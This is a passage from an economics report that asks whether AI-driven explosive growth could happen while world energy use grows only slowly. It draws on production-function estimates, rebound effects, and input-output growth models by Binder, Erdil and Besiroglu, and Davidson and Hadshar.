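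The world has about 3.6 billion workers. If each worker's daily work took 10 million tokens, doing all of it with AI for 250 days a year would take about 10,800 terawatt-hours. That is 38% of current electricity use, but about 6% of total energy demand. At 100 million tokens a day, it would take almost four times as much electricity as the world now uses. Harder tasks could well require more tokens, since an AI system may have to read more background material, check its work and start again after mistakes. Better models could reduce the number by needing fewer attempts. The number of tokens needed for a day's work is therefore among the most important unknowns in the comparison, and few companies publish it.

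Replacing today's workers would not be enough to produce ten years of explosive growth, though. If each AI worker produced as much as a person does now, a 14-fold increase in output would take about 14 times as many workers. With today's chips, and at 10 million tokens a day each, they would use some 150,000 terawatt-hours, more than five times current electricity use. But if computing efficiency kept doubling every 2.6 years, the energy needed for a day's work would fall about 14-fold over the decade, and the total would stay near 10,800 terawatt-hours. Explosive growth in purely mental work might therefore be compatible with fairly slow energy growth, provided that chips keep improving and the number of tokens per day's work does not rise much.

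There is no comparable trend for robots. Good electric motors already turn around 90% of their electricity into motion, and lifting or cutting a given object takes much the same energy every time. If half of the world's work is physical, robots could do it all with about 3,600 terawatt-hours a year. Fourteen times as much physical work would take around 50,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 27% of the world's present energy demand. Growth of 1.3% a year would raise energy use by only 14% over those ten years. The robots' movements alone would use more than that whole increase, before counting the energy for the steel, cement and chemicals they handled. Designers would surely find machines that need less energy than humanoids for many jobs, but the energy for those materials would remain the bigger problem.

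### The rebound effect

Better efficiency also makes energy-using services cheaper, so people use more of them. Economists call this the rebound effect and express it as the share of the expected saving that disappears:

actual saving = (1 − rebound) × expected saving

If the rebound is 50%, a machine that should save 10 units of energy saves 5. If the rebound is above 100%, the efficiency gain raises total energy use. This is now called the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal use.

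Estimates of the economy-wide rebound vary widely because nobody can observe what energy use would have been without the efficiency improvement. Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2021 and concluded that rebound may erode more than half of expected energy savings. According to the IEA, new air conditioners have become 45% more efficient since 2005, yet energy use for cooling has grown by more than 4% a year since 2000. Cheaper cooling probably contributed, but rising incomes in hot countries explain much of the growth. Car buyers have offset part of the efficiency gain by choosing larger vehicles, and SUVs made up 48% of new car sales in 2023.

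In computing, efficiency gains have sometimes offset growing demand and sometimes not. Data centres roughly doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005. Companies then paid more attention to efficiency, and electricity use hardly grew between 2010 and 2018 even though demand for computing rose fast. When AI took off, researchers often used the efficiency gains to train larger models. Koomey and Masanet nevertheless reject the Jevons paradox as an explanation of the recent increase in electricity use. They think demand is growing because the technology is new and useful, and would be outpacing efficiency gains anyway. They also think it is impossible to know in advance whether AI, including its effects on the rest of the economy, will raise or lower energy use in the long run.

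They may be right about the present, but rebound would probably be much stronger under full automation. AI workers would both use energy and generate the growth, so anything that made them cheaper would give firms a reason to run more of them. The cost of electricity would do little to limit this. In the token example, a day's work uses 72 cents' worth of electricity. If that work is worth 100 dollars, its electricity could cost more than a hundred times as much and the work would still cover it. The supply of chips or power would then limit the number of AI workers long before the price of electricity did.

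With a rebound of 50%, the energy efficiency of equipment might have to improve by as much as 65% a year, instead of 28%, to hold energy growth at 1.3%. The requirement would lie between these two figures, because some of the extra energy use would produce output that is already counted in the 30% output growth.

### What output statistics would record

These calculations treat output as a single quantity, but statisticians have to build it from millions of prices and amounts. They try to adjust for quality, so a computer that is twice as fast at the same price counts as more output. In the statistics, quality could therefore rise explosively while the quantity of physical goods hardly grows, although the result depends heavily on prices.

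Suppose an economy spends half its income on software and half on physical goods. Over ten years, the quality-adjusted amount of software rises 1,000-fold, while the amount of physical goods and energy use each grow by 1.3% a year. The price of software falls just enough that people still spend half their income on it.

- At the prices of the first year, output rises about 500-fold, or 86% a year.
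- At the prices of the last year, it rises only 2.3-fold, or 9% a year, because the software of the first year is by then almost worthless.
- If statisticians update the prices every year, as most rich countries do, output rises 34-fold, or 42% a year.

The usual method would thus record explosive growth in this economy with constant energy growth, but only because people kept spending half their income on software. Each year, the method weights each product's growth by its share of spending. With half of spending on software and the rest growing by 1.3%, software has to grow by about 59% a year for total output to grow by 30%. If software's share fell to 10%, software would have to grow by almost 290% a year. Products that become very cheap often do lose their share, since people have limited time to use them and start spending on other things. This is one reason why the enormous increase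 in transistors that Jones describes had only a modest effect on measured output.

The statistics would also miss some improvements altogether. Free services have no price to record, and new products have no earlier price for comparison. Many countries measure the output of public hospitals and schools largely by what they cost, so an AI doctor that cured more patients for less money could lower recorded output. Recorded growth could therefore stay well below the growth in what people get.

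Measures of output should arguably count quality. A pill that cures cancer may contain as much material, and take as much energy to make, as one that does nothing, and it would be strange to call them equal output. Gross world product measures value, so growth through better quality would meet the definition of explosive growth. But people who expect an industrial explosion mean growth in physical production, which determines how many robots, power stations or weapons an economy can build. Someone who predicts 30% growth with energy use growing at a constant rate is most plausibly predicting a large rise in the quality of software, medicine and entertainment, while factories grow at about the usual rate.

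## Whether scarce energy would hold back the rest of the economy

Suppose energy use did keep growing by 1.3% a year while AI and robots multiplied every other input to production. Energy is a small part of most firms' costs, but that share could rise very quickly if firms can't easily do without energy. Growth in the whole economy would then slow towards the growth of the energy supply.

### A production function with energy

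A production function is a formula for how much output an economy can make from given inputs. Economists who study energy often use one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [(1 − a) × X<sup>ρ</sup> + a × (B × E)<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

- Y is output.
- X is everything other than energy, such as machines, buildings, human workers and AI systems.
- E is energy use.
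- B is the level of energy-saving technology. If B doubles, each unit of energy does the work of two.
- a is energy's share of costs in the starting year, when Y, X, B and E all equal 1.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between energy and everything else.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. If energy becomes 1% more expensive relative to other inputs, firms use 1% less energy per unit of those inputs when σ is 1, but only 0.2% less when σ is 0.2. When σ is 0, they cannot substitute at all, just as a second driver is no use without a second truck.

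In any year, output growth is roughly an average of the growth of the inputs, weighted by their shares of costs:

growth of Y ≈ (1 − s) × growth of X + s × (growth of E + growth of B)

Here s is energy's current share of costs. When σ is one, s is constant. When σ is below one, s rises whenever effective energy (B × E) grows more slowly than X, so energy, the slower-growing input, gets more and more weight.

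### Growth year by year

Consider a scenario in which energy starts at 7% of costs, energy use grows by 1.3% a year and all other inputs grow by 30% a year. If the elasticity of substitution between energy and the other inputs is one, output grows by about 28% a year indefinitely, so the energy shortage lowers growth by only two percentage points.

An elasticity of 0.2 gives a very different result. The last three columns of the table assume that energy-saving technology improves by 2.5% a year.

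| Year | Output growth, no energy-saving progress | Output growth, with progress | Energy's share of costs | Energy price (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 26.9% | 16% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 22.0% | 23.5% | 31% | 6.8 |
| 3 | 15.4% | 18.4% | 53% | 13 |
| 4 | 8.9% | 12.8% | 73% | 21 |
| 5 | 4.7% | 8.5% | 87% | 26 |
| 7 | 1.8% | 4.8% | 98% | 32 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 3.9% | over 99% | 36 |

Growth falls below half its initial rate in the fourth year and below 5% in the seventh. It then settles at about 3.9%, the combined growth rate of energy use and energy-saving technology. After ten years, output is 2.8 times its starting level, compared with 12 times when the elasticity is one. By then, the economy would have almost 14 times as much of everything other than energy, most of it idle or nearly useless for lack of power.

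Even this somewhat overstates growth, because machines and AI chips are themselves part of the economy's output. Once output growth slowed, X could not keep growing by 30% a year.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity. If effective energy did not grow at all, output could never exceed 1.9 times its starting level at an elasticity of 0.2, however many machines the economy had. The limit would be 14 times the starting level at 0.5 and 140 times at 0.65. With the growth rates in the table and an elasticity of 0.65, output would still grow by 24 to 25% in the tenth year and about 18% in the twentieth.

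### Estimates of how easily firms can replace energy

*Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2019) estimates the elasticity from American data on fossil fuels since 1949. Fuel's share of output rose and fell almost in step with its price, which means firms could hardly cut their use when fuel became expensive. The paper's main estimate of the one-year elasticity is about 0.05, and a second method gives an estimate even closer to zero. At those values, growth would slow even faster than in the table.

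Over longer periods, though, expensive energy leads firms to invent ways of using less. According to Hassler and colleagues, energy-saving technology in the United States improved by 0.1% a year from 1949 to 1973, and by 2.5% a year after the first oil shock. They found a similar but slightly weaker change within manufacturing alone, which suggests that the economy's shift from manufacturing to services does not fully explain the pattern.

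In their model, if energy-saving technology improves too slowly and does not respond to prices, energy's share of costs goes to 100%, as in the table. If researchers can switch to saving energy when it becomes scarce, the share settles at a moderate level. For American fossil fuel, they project a share of just under 7%, with consumption growing by 1.9% a year. Their later world model, in *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2022), also has fairly stable cost shares in the long run.

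However, those projections describe an economy growing at an ordinary rate, where energy-saving technology needs to improve by about 3.5% a year. If energy use rose by 1.3% a year, explosive growth would require that technology to improve by 28% a year. In the trade-off that Hassler and colleagues estimate, it would improve by only about 18% a year even if every researcher worked on it. An economy limited by energy could then grow by about 19% a year, which is extraordinarily fast but not explosive. AI might raise this limit by adding to the total amount of research, which the model holds fixed. But the 18% figure is already extrapolated far beyond the data, and faster progress in saving energy has come with slower progress elsewhere. The sharp improvement after 1973 coincided with a slowdown in American productivity growth.

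Stern and Kander (2011), in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth*, fitted a similar production function to a much longer record, two centuries of Swedish data, and found an elasticity of 0.64 to 0.69. They counted food for workers and fodder for animals as energy, along with firewood and modern fuels. On this measure, energy in 1800 was worth about 90% of gross domestic product (GDP), or roughly half of all costs when energy is counted among them. By 2000 it was worth just over 10% of GDP.

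Energy became less important in Sweden because its effective supply grew quickly. People used more of it, switched to more useful forms such as electricity, and found better ways to use each unit. In a simulation where energy use stayed at its 1800 level, income per person in 2000 was only 42% of what it was in the main simulation. When fuel quality and energy-saving technology also stayed at their 1800 levels, income per person fell to a third of its starting level. Stern and Kander don't regard these as realistic histories, since people would have saved, invented and had children differently if energy had been so scarce. But if the economy grew explosively while the energy supply grew slowly, energy would become more important again. In the table, its share of all costs returns to half within three years.

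Researchers still dispute whether energy drove industrialisation. Pezzey, Stern and Lu (2017) list many who give coal a crucial role and several who think Britain could have grown without much more of it. In a statistical study, Jakob Madsen and colleagues found that changes in coal production had no significant effect on the growth of British labour productivity between 1700 and 1915 once they accounted for innovation. Stern and Kander reply that much of the innovation consisted of learning to use coal, and that the method could detect only short-run effects. They also concede that their own results might partly reflect a shift from energy-intensive household production to other sectors.

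The American and Swedish estimates differ partly because they cover different fuels and periods, but mainly because they measure adjustment over different lengths of time. In the short run, firms mostly have to use the machines they already own, while over decades they can replace them all. Explosive growth would leave much less time to adjust, which suggests an elasticity closer to the short-run figure, although faster replacement of old equipment would make substitution easier than in the 1970s.

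In an economy full of AI systems, firms could also outbid other users for electricity, because a day's work by an AI system may be worth a hundred times as much as the power it uses. Closing an aluminium smelter and using its electricity to run a data centre would raise output without any new energy supply. This could sustain fast growth in mental work for some years, although the economy would eventually run out of users to outbid. No historical estimate includes such substitution, so an elasticity of 0.2 may be too pessimistic for the early years.

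### Erdil and Besiroglu's case against bottlenecks

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some physical limit must eventually stop growth, but doubt that it would do so before growth became explosive. They calculate that growth could accelerate only if doubling every input that investment can expand, such as machines and AI systems, raised output by at least about 60% (a factor of 2<sup>0.68</sup>) while the other inputs stayed fixed. New ideas would supply the rest, and the calculation allows for each new idea taking more research than the last.

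If energy always took 7% of costs, doubling everything else with a fixed energy supply would raise output by about 91%, which easily passes this test. But the exponent is one minus energy's share of costs, so the test fails once that share exceeds 32%, which happens in the table just after the end of the second year. Their argument therefore works only if substitution is fairly easy or the energy supply can grow.

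They think output could grow at least a hundredfold before energy or land ran short, even if resource use rose in proportion. Their estimate of the sunlight reaching the Earth is about a thousand times their figure for world energy use, and people have built on only about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. The energy comparison is cautious, since their figure for world energy use is about double the actual one. At 30% a year, a hundredfold increase takes nearly 18 years, so explosive growth could continue for quite a while before reaching these limits.

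Erdil and Besiroglu derive a more pessimistic estimate from past growth. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck has appeared in that time, the limit on how fast human populations can grow. A simple statistical rule based on that record gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold again. They find the evidence on specific resources ambiguous but still think the true probability is much lower. Existing estimates suggest that output would rise by well over 60% in their test, and even if it did not, the rapid growth of an AI workforce could produce explosive growth for some time. They call it "unlikely" that this objection blocks explosive growth.

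Enough sunlight is available that the world would not soon run out of energy, but the supply of sunlight does not determine how fast people would build the equipment to collect it. At 1.3% a year, energy use would take more than five centuries to rise a thousandfold.

Besiroglu's test for a resource bottleneck, from his debate with Clancy, has the same gap, because it sets no deadline for increasing supply. To count as a bottleneck, a resource must be vital, very hard to replace even with advanced technology, and so scarce that a huge effort could not increase its supply by something like a factor of ten. Energy is clearly vital, and hard to replace in the short run, but it fails the last condition because nothing in physics prevents a tenfold increase. But an economy growing by 30% a year becomes ten times as large in under nine years, so it could still run short of energy if supply took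 longer to grow.

In his debate with Besiroglu, Clancy doubts that any single bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, but he thinks many small ones together could. Builders need planning permission and environmental assessments, some industries need rare materials, and democratic governments change their rules slowly. Industries that avoid all these obstacles might grow explosively, but their products would become cheap and make up a shrinking share of the economy. Besiroglu replies that the enormous gains from AI would give governments and firms strong reasons to remove obstacles. Clancy finds this somewhat circular, because the gains will be enormous only if AI has already overcome many of the obstacles.

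In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond argues that Erdil and Besiroglu's result depends on new ideas offsetting diminishing returns to machines and AI workers. He expects the benefit from extra research to shrink towards zero without a major breakthrough. In that case, even a small fixed input would slowly reduce growth. The effect would be weak if energy stayed at 7% of costs, since a hundredfold increase in capital would reduce output per unit of capital by only 28%. It would be severe if energy's share rose as it does in the table.

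Hammond does not think energy is the main problem. He can hardly imagine sustained growth of 30%, even with cheap fusion power, because he thinks existing laws, property rights and political institutions could not handle such rapid change. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of about 10% a year, with a peak of around 15%, but Hammond answers that China started from a much lower base. If institutions did slow growth, they would probably slow the energy supply early on, because power stations, transmission lines and mines need more permits and land than most investments do.

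### Energy supply as something people build

The table's assumption that energy supply grows by 1.3% a year regardless of price is hard to defend, because people build energy supply much as they build factories. In the table, energy becomes 26 times as expensive within five years. At that price, a solar farm that now takes 20 years to pay for itself would take less than one, if construction costs stayed the same. Investors would surely build as many as they could.

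If the economy could turn output into new energy supply at a constant cost, investors would put money into energy until it earned the same return there as in robots or AI chips. Energy use would then grow at the same rate as the rest of the economy, apart from gains in energy-saving technology. For example, if output grew by 30% a year and energy-saving technology improved by 2.5% a year, energy use would grow by about 27% a year. Energy's share of costs would stay moderate, and scarcity would do little to limit growth.

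A low elasticity stops explosive growth if energy supply is fixed, but if investors can expand supply, it gives them a stronger reason to do so, because the other machines are almost useless without more power. In either case, explosive growth does not continue for long with energy use growing by 1.3% a year.

Hassler and colleagues' estimates cannot rule out this response. For simplicity, the researchers treat fossil fuel as a finite stock that costs nothing to extract, so a higher price cannot lead to new power stations. The very low elasticity they estimate is good evidence that a sudden energy shortage would be painful, but it does not show how long the shortage would last.

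The necessary investment would be large but not absurd. According to the IEA, the world invested about 3.3 trillion dollars in energy in 2025, or roughly 3% of its output. If energy equipment wears out at 5% a year, raising growth in supply from 1.3% to 30% would require annual construction to rise from 6.3% of the existing stock to 35%. At today's costs, this would take about a sixth of world output. Erdil and Besiroglu set aside a fifth of output for all investment, which overlaps somewhat with the energy figure because their cost of an AI worker includes its electricity. Even without any overlap, the two would total a little over a third of output, and China has invested more than that for long periods.

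Costs would not stay constant. Builders might run short of copper or good sites, and they would need time to expand the factories that make turbines, panels and transformers. These delays could make the first years of an AI boom resemble the table, with very expensive energy and disappointing growth. But delays would not keep energy growth at 1.3% for decades, because high prices would fund more factories each year and supply would then grow faster.

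### What could keep energy growth constant

If energy productivity rose fast enough, energy use could grow slowly without any shortage, and energy would remain cheap. But if energy became 10 or 20 times as expensive and supply still grew by only 1.3% a year, something would have to be stopping people from making very profitable investments.

Regulation is the most plausible obstacle, because it already stops or delays many energy projects. Besiroglu accepts that it has arguably held back nuclear power. But countries that restricted nuclear power could burn coal and gas instead, so they lost relatively little output. The loss would be far greater in an economy short of all energy. When energy is 7% of costs, permitting 1% more energy supply raises output by about 0.07%. In the fifth year of the table, it would raise output by nearly 0.9%.

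The restrictions would also have to cover most of the world. If one large country allowed rapid construction, data centres and factories would move there, and world energy use would grow faster even if every other country kept its rules. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of Britain, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. Power stations are much harder to hide than blueprints, so a government could enforce limits on them at home, but it would still have trouble persuading rival governments to do the same.

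Local opposition can be very effective against a particular power line or wind farm. But developers selling such valuable electricity could offer neighbours a great deal of money, or build in deserts and at sea. Payments might be less persuasive if AI had already made the neighbours rich. Still, separate local disputes seem unlikely to hold growth to the same low rate worldwide, year after year.

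War can hold energy use down, as the closure of the Strait of Hormuz did in 2026. But it usually damages the rest of the economy, and governments respond to lost supplies by developing new ones. A war between major powers might stop explosive growth altogether, but it would be unlikely to keep energy growth low while factories and AI systems multiplied.

The remaining possibility is that governments agree to limit energy use because they fear rapid change or its environmental effects. A climate agreement would probably restrict fossil fuels and leave solar and nuclear power free to grow. An agreement to slow AI might restrict electricity for data centres, which are large and visible. Erdil and Besiroglu think governments could enforce limits on very large AI training runs for some time, though better software and chips would gradually weaken those limits. A limit on all energy use would be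 harder to evade, but it would also restrict the robots, factories and AI systems behind the growth. If governments held energy growth at 1.3% a year, they would end explosive growth within a few years, unless energy productivity was already rising by about 28% a year.

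## How fast an automated economy could expand its energy supply

A fully automated economy could build power stations, mines, pipelines and grids without needing more workers, so the limit on construction would be how fast factories and power stations could produce more of both. Economists can estimate that speed from input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In the same decade, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find what is now called the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its surplus output.

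### An economy with two industries

Imagine an automated economy that produces only energy and machines. Each machine works either in a factory or in a power station.

- In a factory, a machine makes one new machine a year and uses 3 units of energy.
- In a power station, a machine produces 2 units of energy a year.
- One machine in ten wears out each year.

Each machine in a factory needs the energy from one and a half machines in power stations, so an economy with 100 machines grows fastest with 40 in factories and 60 in power stations. The power stations produce the 120 units of energy that the factories need. The factories make 40 new machines, of which 10 replace worn-out ones, so the economy ends the year with 130 machines, a Von Neumann growth rate of 30% a year.

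The same balance applies to each good in an economy of any size:

output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × amount in existing equipment

For machines, 40 = 0 + 10 + growth rate × 100, so the growth rate is 30%. For energy, 120 = 120 + 0 + 0, because equipment is not made of energy.

Energy output also grows by 30% a year, from 120 units to 156. As long as production methods stay the same, energy and output must grow at the same rate. A single improvement in methods interrupts this only briefly. If a new machine took only 1.5 units of energy to make, 57 of the 100 machines could work in factories. Energy use would fall by 29% at the changeover, then grow by 47% a year along with the rest of the economy. Growth would be slower if energy took more machines to produce. If each machine in a power station produced 1 unit instead of 2, the economy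 could grow by only 15% a year.

### The American economy with machines instead of workers

Binder did this calculation for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of online essays. He used 2017 government tables that divide the economy into 398 sectors, and data on how much equipment each sector owns and how fast it wears out. In his model, machines replace every worker. A $30,000 robot body works around the clock in place of about four people, and $425,000 of data-centre equipment does the thinking of about 130 people. Every industry otherwise keeps its 2017 methods.

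If plants run day and night and stop only when they have to, for example for maintenance, the maximum growth rate is 0.79 a year. This is a continuous rate, which means that new equipment starts helping to make more equipment at once. The economy grows by a factor of e<sup>0.79</sup>, or 2.2, each year and doubles in about ten and a half months. The rate would be 0.56 if plants kept their present hours and 1.26 if they never stopped. Even if robot bodies cost ten times as much and each worker's job took ten times as much computing, the rate with round-the-clock running would still be 0.46, or 58% a year.

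Binder then made the calculation more realistic step by step. The table shows his results for round-the-clock operation, with each row adding a step to those above it.

| Assumption added | Rate (continuous) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 134% | 0.8 years |
| Firms pay for robots and computing | 0.79 | 120% | 0.9 years |
| Mines and wells need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 101% | 1.0 years |
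| New equipment takes 1 month to come into use, new buildings 6 months | 0.59 | 80% | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the surplus | 0.32 | 38% | 2.2 years |

Consumption lowers growth more than anything else in the table. Binder estimated it with the Ramsey model, which economists commonly use to weigh consumption now against more consumption later. In his example, people reinvest a little over half of the surplus. With the same assumptions but plants running their present hours, growth would be 26% a year, slightly too slow to count as explosive. Explosive growth therefore requires both the physical capacity for it and the reinvestment of a large part of what the machines produce.

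An economy growing at its maximum rate would consist largely of heavy industry. Machinery would rise from 1% of output to 17%, construction from 5% to almost 20%, and basic metals from 0.6% to almost 7%. Rapid growth is also why steel and cement dominated China's energy use during its construction boom.

Input-output tables have a good record over short periods. In 1945, Leontief used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder he was right to within a couple of percentage points. But American industries changed fairly little over those five years, and nobody has tested the method on an economy in which machinery's share of output rises sixteenfold.

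The results seem to hold in other rich countries too. Across 16 rich countries, the maximum rate with free labour and present running hours averages 0.54 a year, the same as the American figure from equally coarse tables. The rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The comparison leaves out China and India, which together use about a third of the world's energy. Binder could not find reliable Chinese data, but he expects a somewhat higher rate there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment.

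Binder also thinks that automated firms would soon abandon the methods of 2017. They would not need offices, canteens or payroll departments, and they could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine made to last thirty years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. Cheap robot labour would even make some old methods attractive again. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less equipment for each tonne, and the maximum growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since then. With these changes, he estimates a maximum growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. However, most of the changes save equipment or buildings rather than energy, and the old mills used far more fuel per tonne than modern ones. An economy that grew faster this way could therefore need its energy supply to grow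 even faster.

### Why energy supply would double slowly at first

Today's economy could not grow at these rates immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the years of adjustment with a coarser table of 71 sectors. It calculates the fastest route from the present economy to the ideal one without ever reducing consumption. On this route, output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Among the sectors that matter most for growth, utilities, which supply electricity, gas and water, expand the slowest.

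To see why, suppose the two-industry economy starts with only 20 machines in factories and 80 in power stations. The power stations produce 160 units of energy. Households use 100 units throughout, and the economy invests everything else in growth.

| Year | Machines in factories | Machines in power stations | Growth in energy over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 36 | 104 | 13% |
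| 6 | 71 | 157 | 19% |
| 9 | 148 | 272 | 23% |

The number of factory machines doubles in three and a half years, but energy supply takes six years to double, because most power stations serve households at first and household supply does not need to grow. The next doubling of energy supply takes less than four years. By then, factories use most of the energy, and growth approaches the maximum of 30% a year.

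In Binder's model, too, energy starts out as a large part of the economy, so there is little spare capacity elsewhere to redirect towards it. Power stations and grids are also expensive to build relative to their revenue. Tearing down existing property would hardly help, because most of the United States' roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets are in use, and houses contain little that a power station needs.

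Binder gives his results as doubling times, which can be converted to average yearly growth rates and compared with the 1.3% growth in world energy use in 2025.

| Running hours, construction delay and saving | First doubling | Growth per year | Second doubling | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round the clock, no delay, all surplus reinvested | 2.4 years | 33% | 1.4 years | 64% |
| Present hours, no delay, all surplus reinvested | 4.3 years | 17% | 1.9 years | 44% |
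| Round the clock, half-year delay, 50% of output saved | 4.3 years | 17% | 2.3 years | 35% |
| Round the clock, half-year delay, 30% saved | 5.3 years | 14% | 3.2 years | 24% |
| Round the clock, one-year delay, 30% saved | 6.7 years | 11% | over 3.3 years | under 24% |

Binder thinks a first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. Even in the slowest case in the table, energy supply grows more than eight times as fast as world energy use does now. China's energy use grew at a comparable rate only in 2003 and 2004.

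The table also suggests that energy use would start growing faster than its present trend several years before economic growth became explosive. Binder regards energy production as the best single measure of the size of an automated economy. By that measure, an economy with a half-year delay and 50% saving would grow by 17% a year during the first doubling and pass 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, only during the second. The value of output could grow faster than this if AI also improved software and medicine, which Binder's model leaves out.

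These figures describe one country, and the United States uses about a seventh of the world's energy. If American energy use grew by 17% a year while energy use elsewhere kept growing by 1.3%, world energy use would grow by about 3.5% a year, slightly above the range this report counts as constant energy growth. During the second doubling, when American energy use would grow by 35% a year, world growth would exceed 9%. An industrial explosion in a single large country could end constant energy growth worldwide within about five years.

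Construction delays are probably the weakest part of the estimate. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robots working day and night could finish large buildings in three to six months. He counts only about half of that time as delay, because builders pay for materials gradually, including some shortly before the building opens.

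Solar farms might fit this schedule, but today's nuclear plants and long power lines take many years to build, and buyers of large gas turbines and transformers face long waits. Binder leaves time on waiting lists out of his estimates of construction time, because it depends on how many customers are in the queue and not on how long a transformer takes to make. That is reasonable for an economy already growing steadily, but a sudden investment boom would begin with such queues. His 71-sector table can show these shortages only roughly, because it groups makers of transformers with makers of lamps and refrigerators.

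Binder's planner also knows from the first day where to invest every dollar, while real investors would take time to believe in the boom and would make mistakes. On the other hand, firms would probably have built many robots and power stations before full automation, which would shorten the adjustment. Binder does not estimate which effect is larger.

A slow start would delay the doubling relatively little, because an automated sector that reinvests its output grows exponentially whatever its initial size. In a simpler model, Binder calculates that investing 13% of American output in such a sector each year would double total output in about five years, while investing only 0.1% would double it in about twelve.

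### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, divides AI-driven industrial growth into three stages. In the first, robots are still scarce, and AI systems direct human workers. In the second, robot factories run fully autonomously. The third is atomically precise manufacturing, in which very small machines assemble products atom by atom.

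Davidson and Hadshar think AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They estimate that expert guidance would double each worker's output, better-run organisations would triple output, and people who lost office jobs would double the manual workforce. Together, these factors multiply output by twelve, which they round down to ten.

Tenfold growth in output within "a few years" would be very hard to reconcile with Binder's results for energy. If "a few years" means five, output would grow by 58% a year. In his model, utilities take between 4.9 and 7.7 years to grow eightfold, even with robots doing the work and no construction delays. Good management could cut waste and keep factories running longer, but making steel would still require heat. Tenfold output in five years would therefore require either a large improvement in energy productivity or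 goods that take much less energy to make.

For the robot factories, Davidson and Hadshar measure speed by how long the world's stock of robots takes to double. The most recent doubling took six years, or about 12% growth a year. With present technology but plentiful AI labour, they tentatively estimate that the first doublings of self-replicating robots would take "on the order of a year". Binder's model also settles into a doubling time of about a year for robots, and he notes that the research group Epoch AI estimated 10 to 16 months based on the growth of earlier kinds of robots.

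The number of robots could at first double much faster than the power supply, because there are so few of them. In Binder's model, the United States has more than 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. At 1 kilowatt each, 300 million robots running all the time would use about 9% of the world's present electricity. Most of the energy demand would come from the factories where they worked.

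Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shorten. Even with constant technology, a stock of robots that can copy itself grows exponentially. Any improvement that makes robots cheaper or quicker to build raises the growth rate, and a larger industrial base can run more experiments and so find more improvements. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss why this feedback may be stronger in physical industry than in software, as well as a case for doubling times as short as a week.

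An estimate that energy use could double in a week depends much more on speculation about future technology than an estimate of one year does, because nobody has run an industry that grows that fast. Such growth also could not last, since energy use would rise a thousandfold in ten weeks. The better-supported estimate of one year is already enough to rule out constant energy growth once robots make up a substantial part of the economy.

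### Whether an automated economy would run out of oil

Binder's fastest growth rates assume that industry keeps burning oil, coal and gas as it did in 2017, but oil supplies could not sustain this for long. Binder estimates that people have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far and could still recover about 1,500 billion. Making today's buildings and equipment took roughly 500 billion barrels. Doubling that stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion, including fuel for transport and other uses during construction. Quadrupling it would take 1,500 billion for construction alone, which is all the recoverable oil that remains. If the world economy grew as fast as utilities do in Binder's model, this could happen within a decade of full automation.

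Gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal much longer. Firms can turn coal or gas into liquid fuel, and some already do. But burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate, so Binder also considers an economy that runs entirely on electricity. Its demand for electricity would rise by only 42%, because he assumes one unit of electricity can replace three units of fuel. However, power stations would need more equipment for each unit of electricity, which would slow down the rest of the economy, as in the two-industry economy.

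The table shows the maximum annual growth if a single technology supplied all electricity, using costs for three different years. Like the 120% a year for the fossil-fuelled economy, these figures assume round-the-clock running, full reinvestment and no construction delays.

| Source of electricity | 2023 costs | Projected 2030 costs | Projected 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar with four hours of storage | 45% | 57% | 63% |
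| Nuclear | 62% | 65% | 67% |
| Wind | 77% | 92% | 95% |
| Solar without storage | 84% | 97% | 110% |

The figures for wind and for solar without storage are too optimistic, since factories could not run around the clock on either source alone. Even four hours of battery storage would not last through the night, and larger batteries would lower growth further. A real grid would need less storage because it would mix several sources, but it would also need long power lines and backup plants, which Binder leaves out. He concludes elsewhere that an economy without fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one.

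Saving matters here too. If a solar-powered economy at 2030 costs reinvested only half its surplus, it would grow by about 25% a year, even before construction delays. That would not quite be explosive growth, but energy use would still grow about nineteen times as fast as it does today. (Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows for better energy technology and starts from energy payback times, so its growth rates are not comparable with these.)

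Metals are a smaller problem than oil. Most of the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of equipment would mean mining about as much copper again, from poorer ores. Binder estimates that mines would then need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of copper, and 3.3 times as much if the economy grew tenfold. Iron ore is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, but making aluminium takes a lot of electricity, so the switch would add to energy demand.

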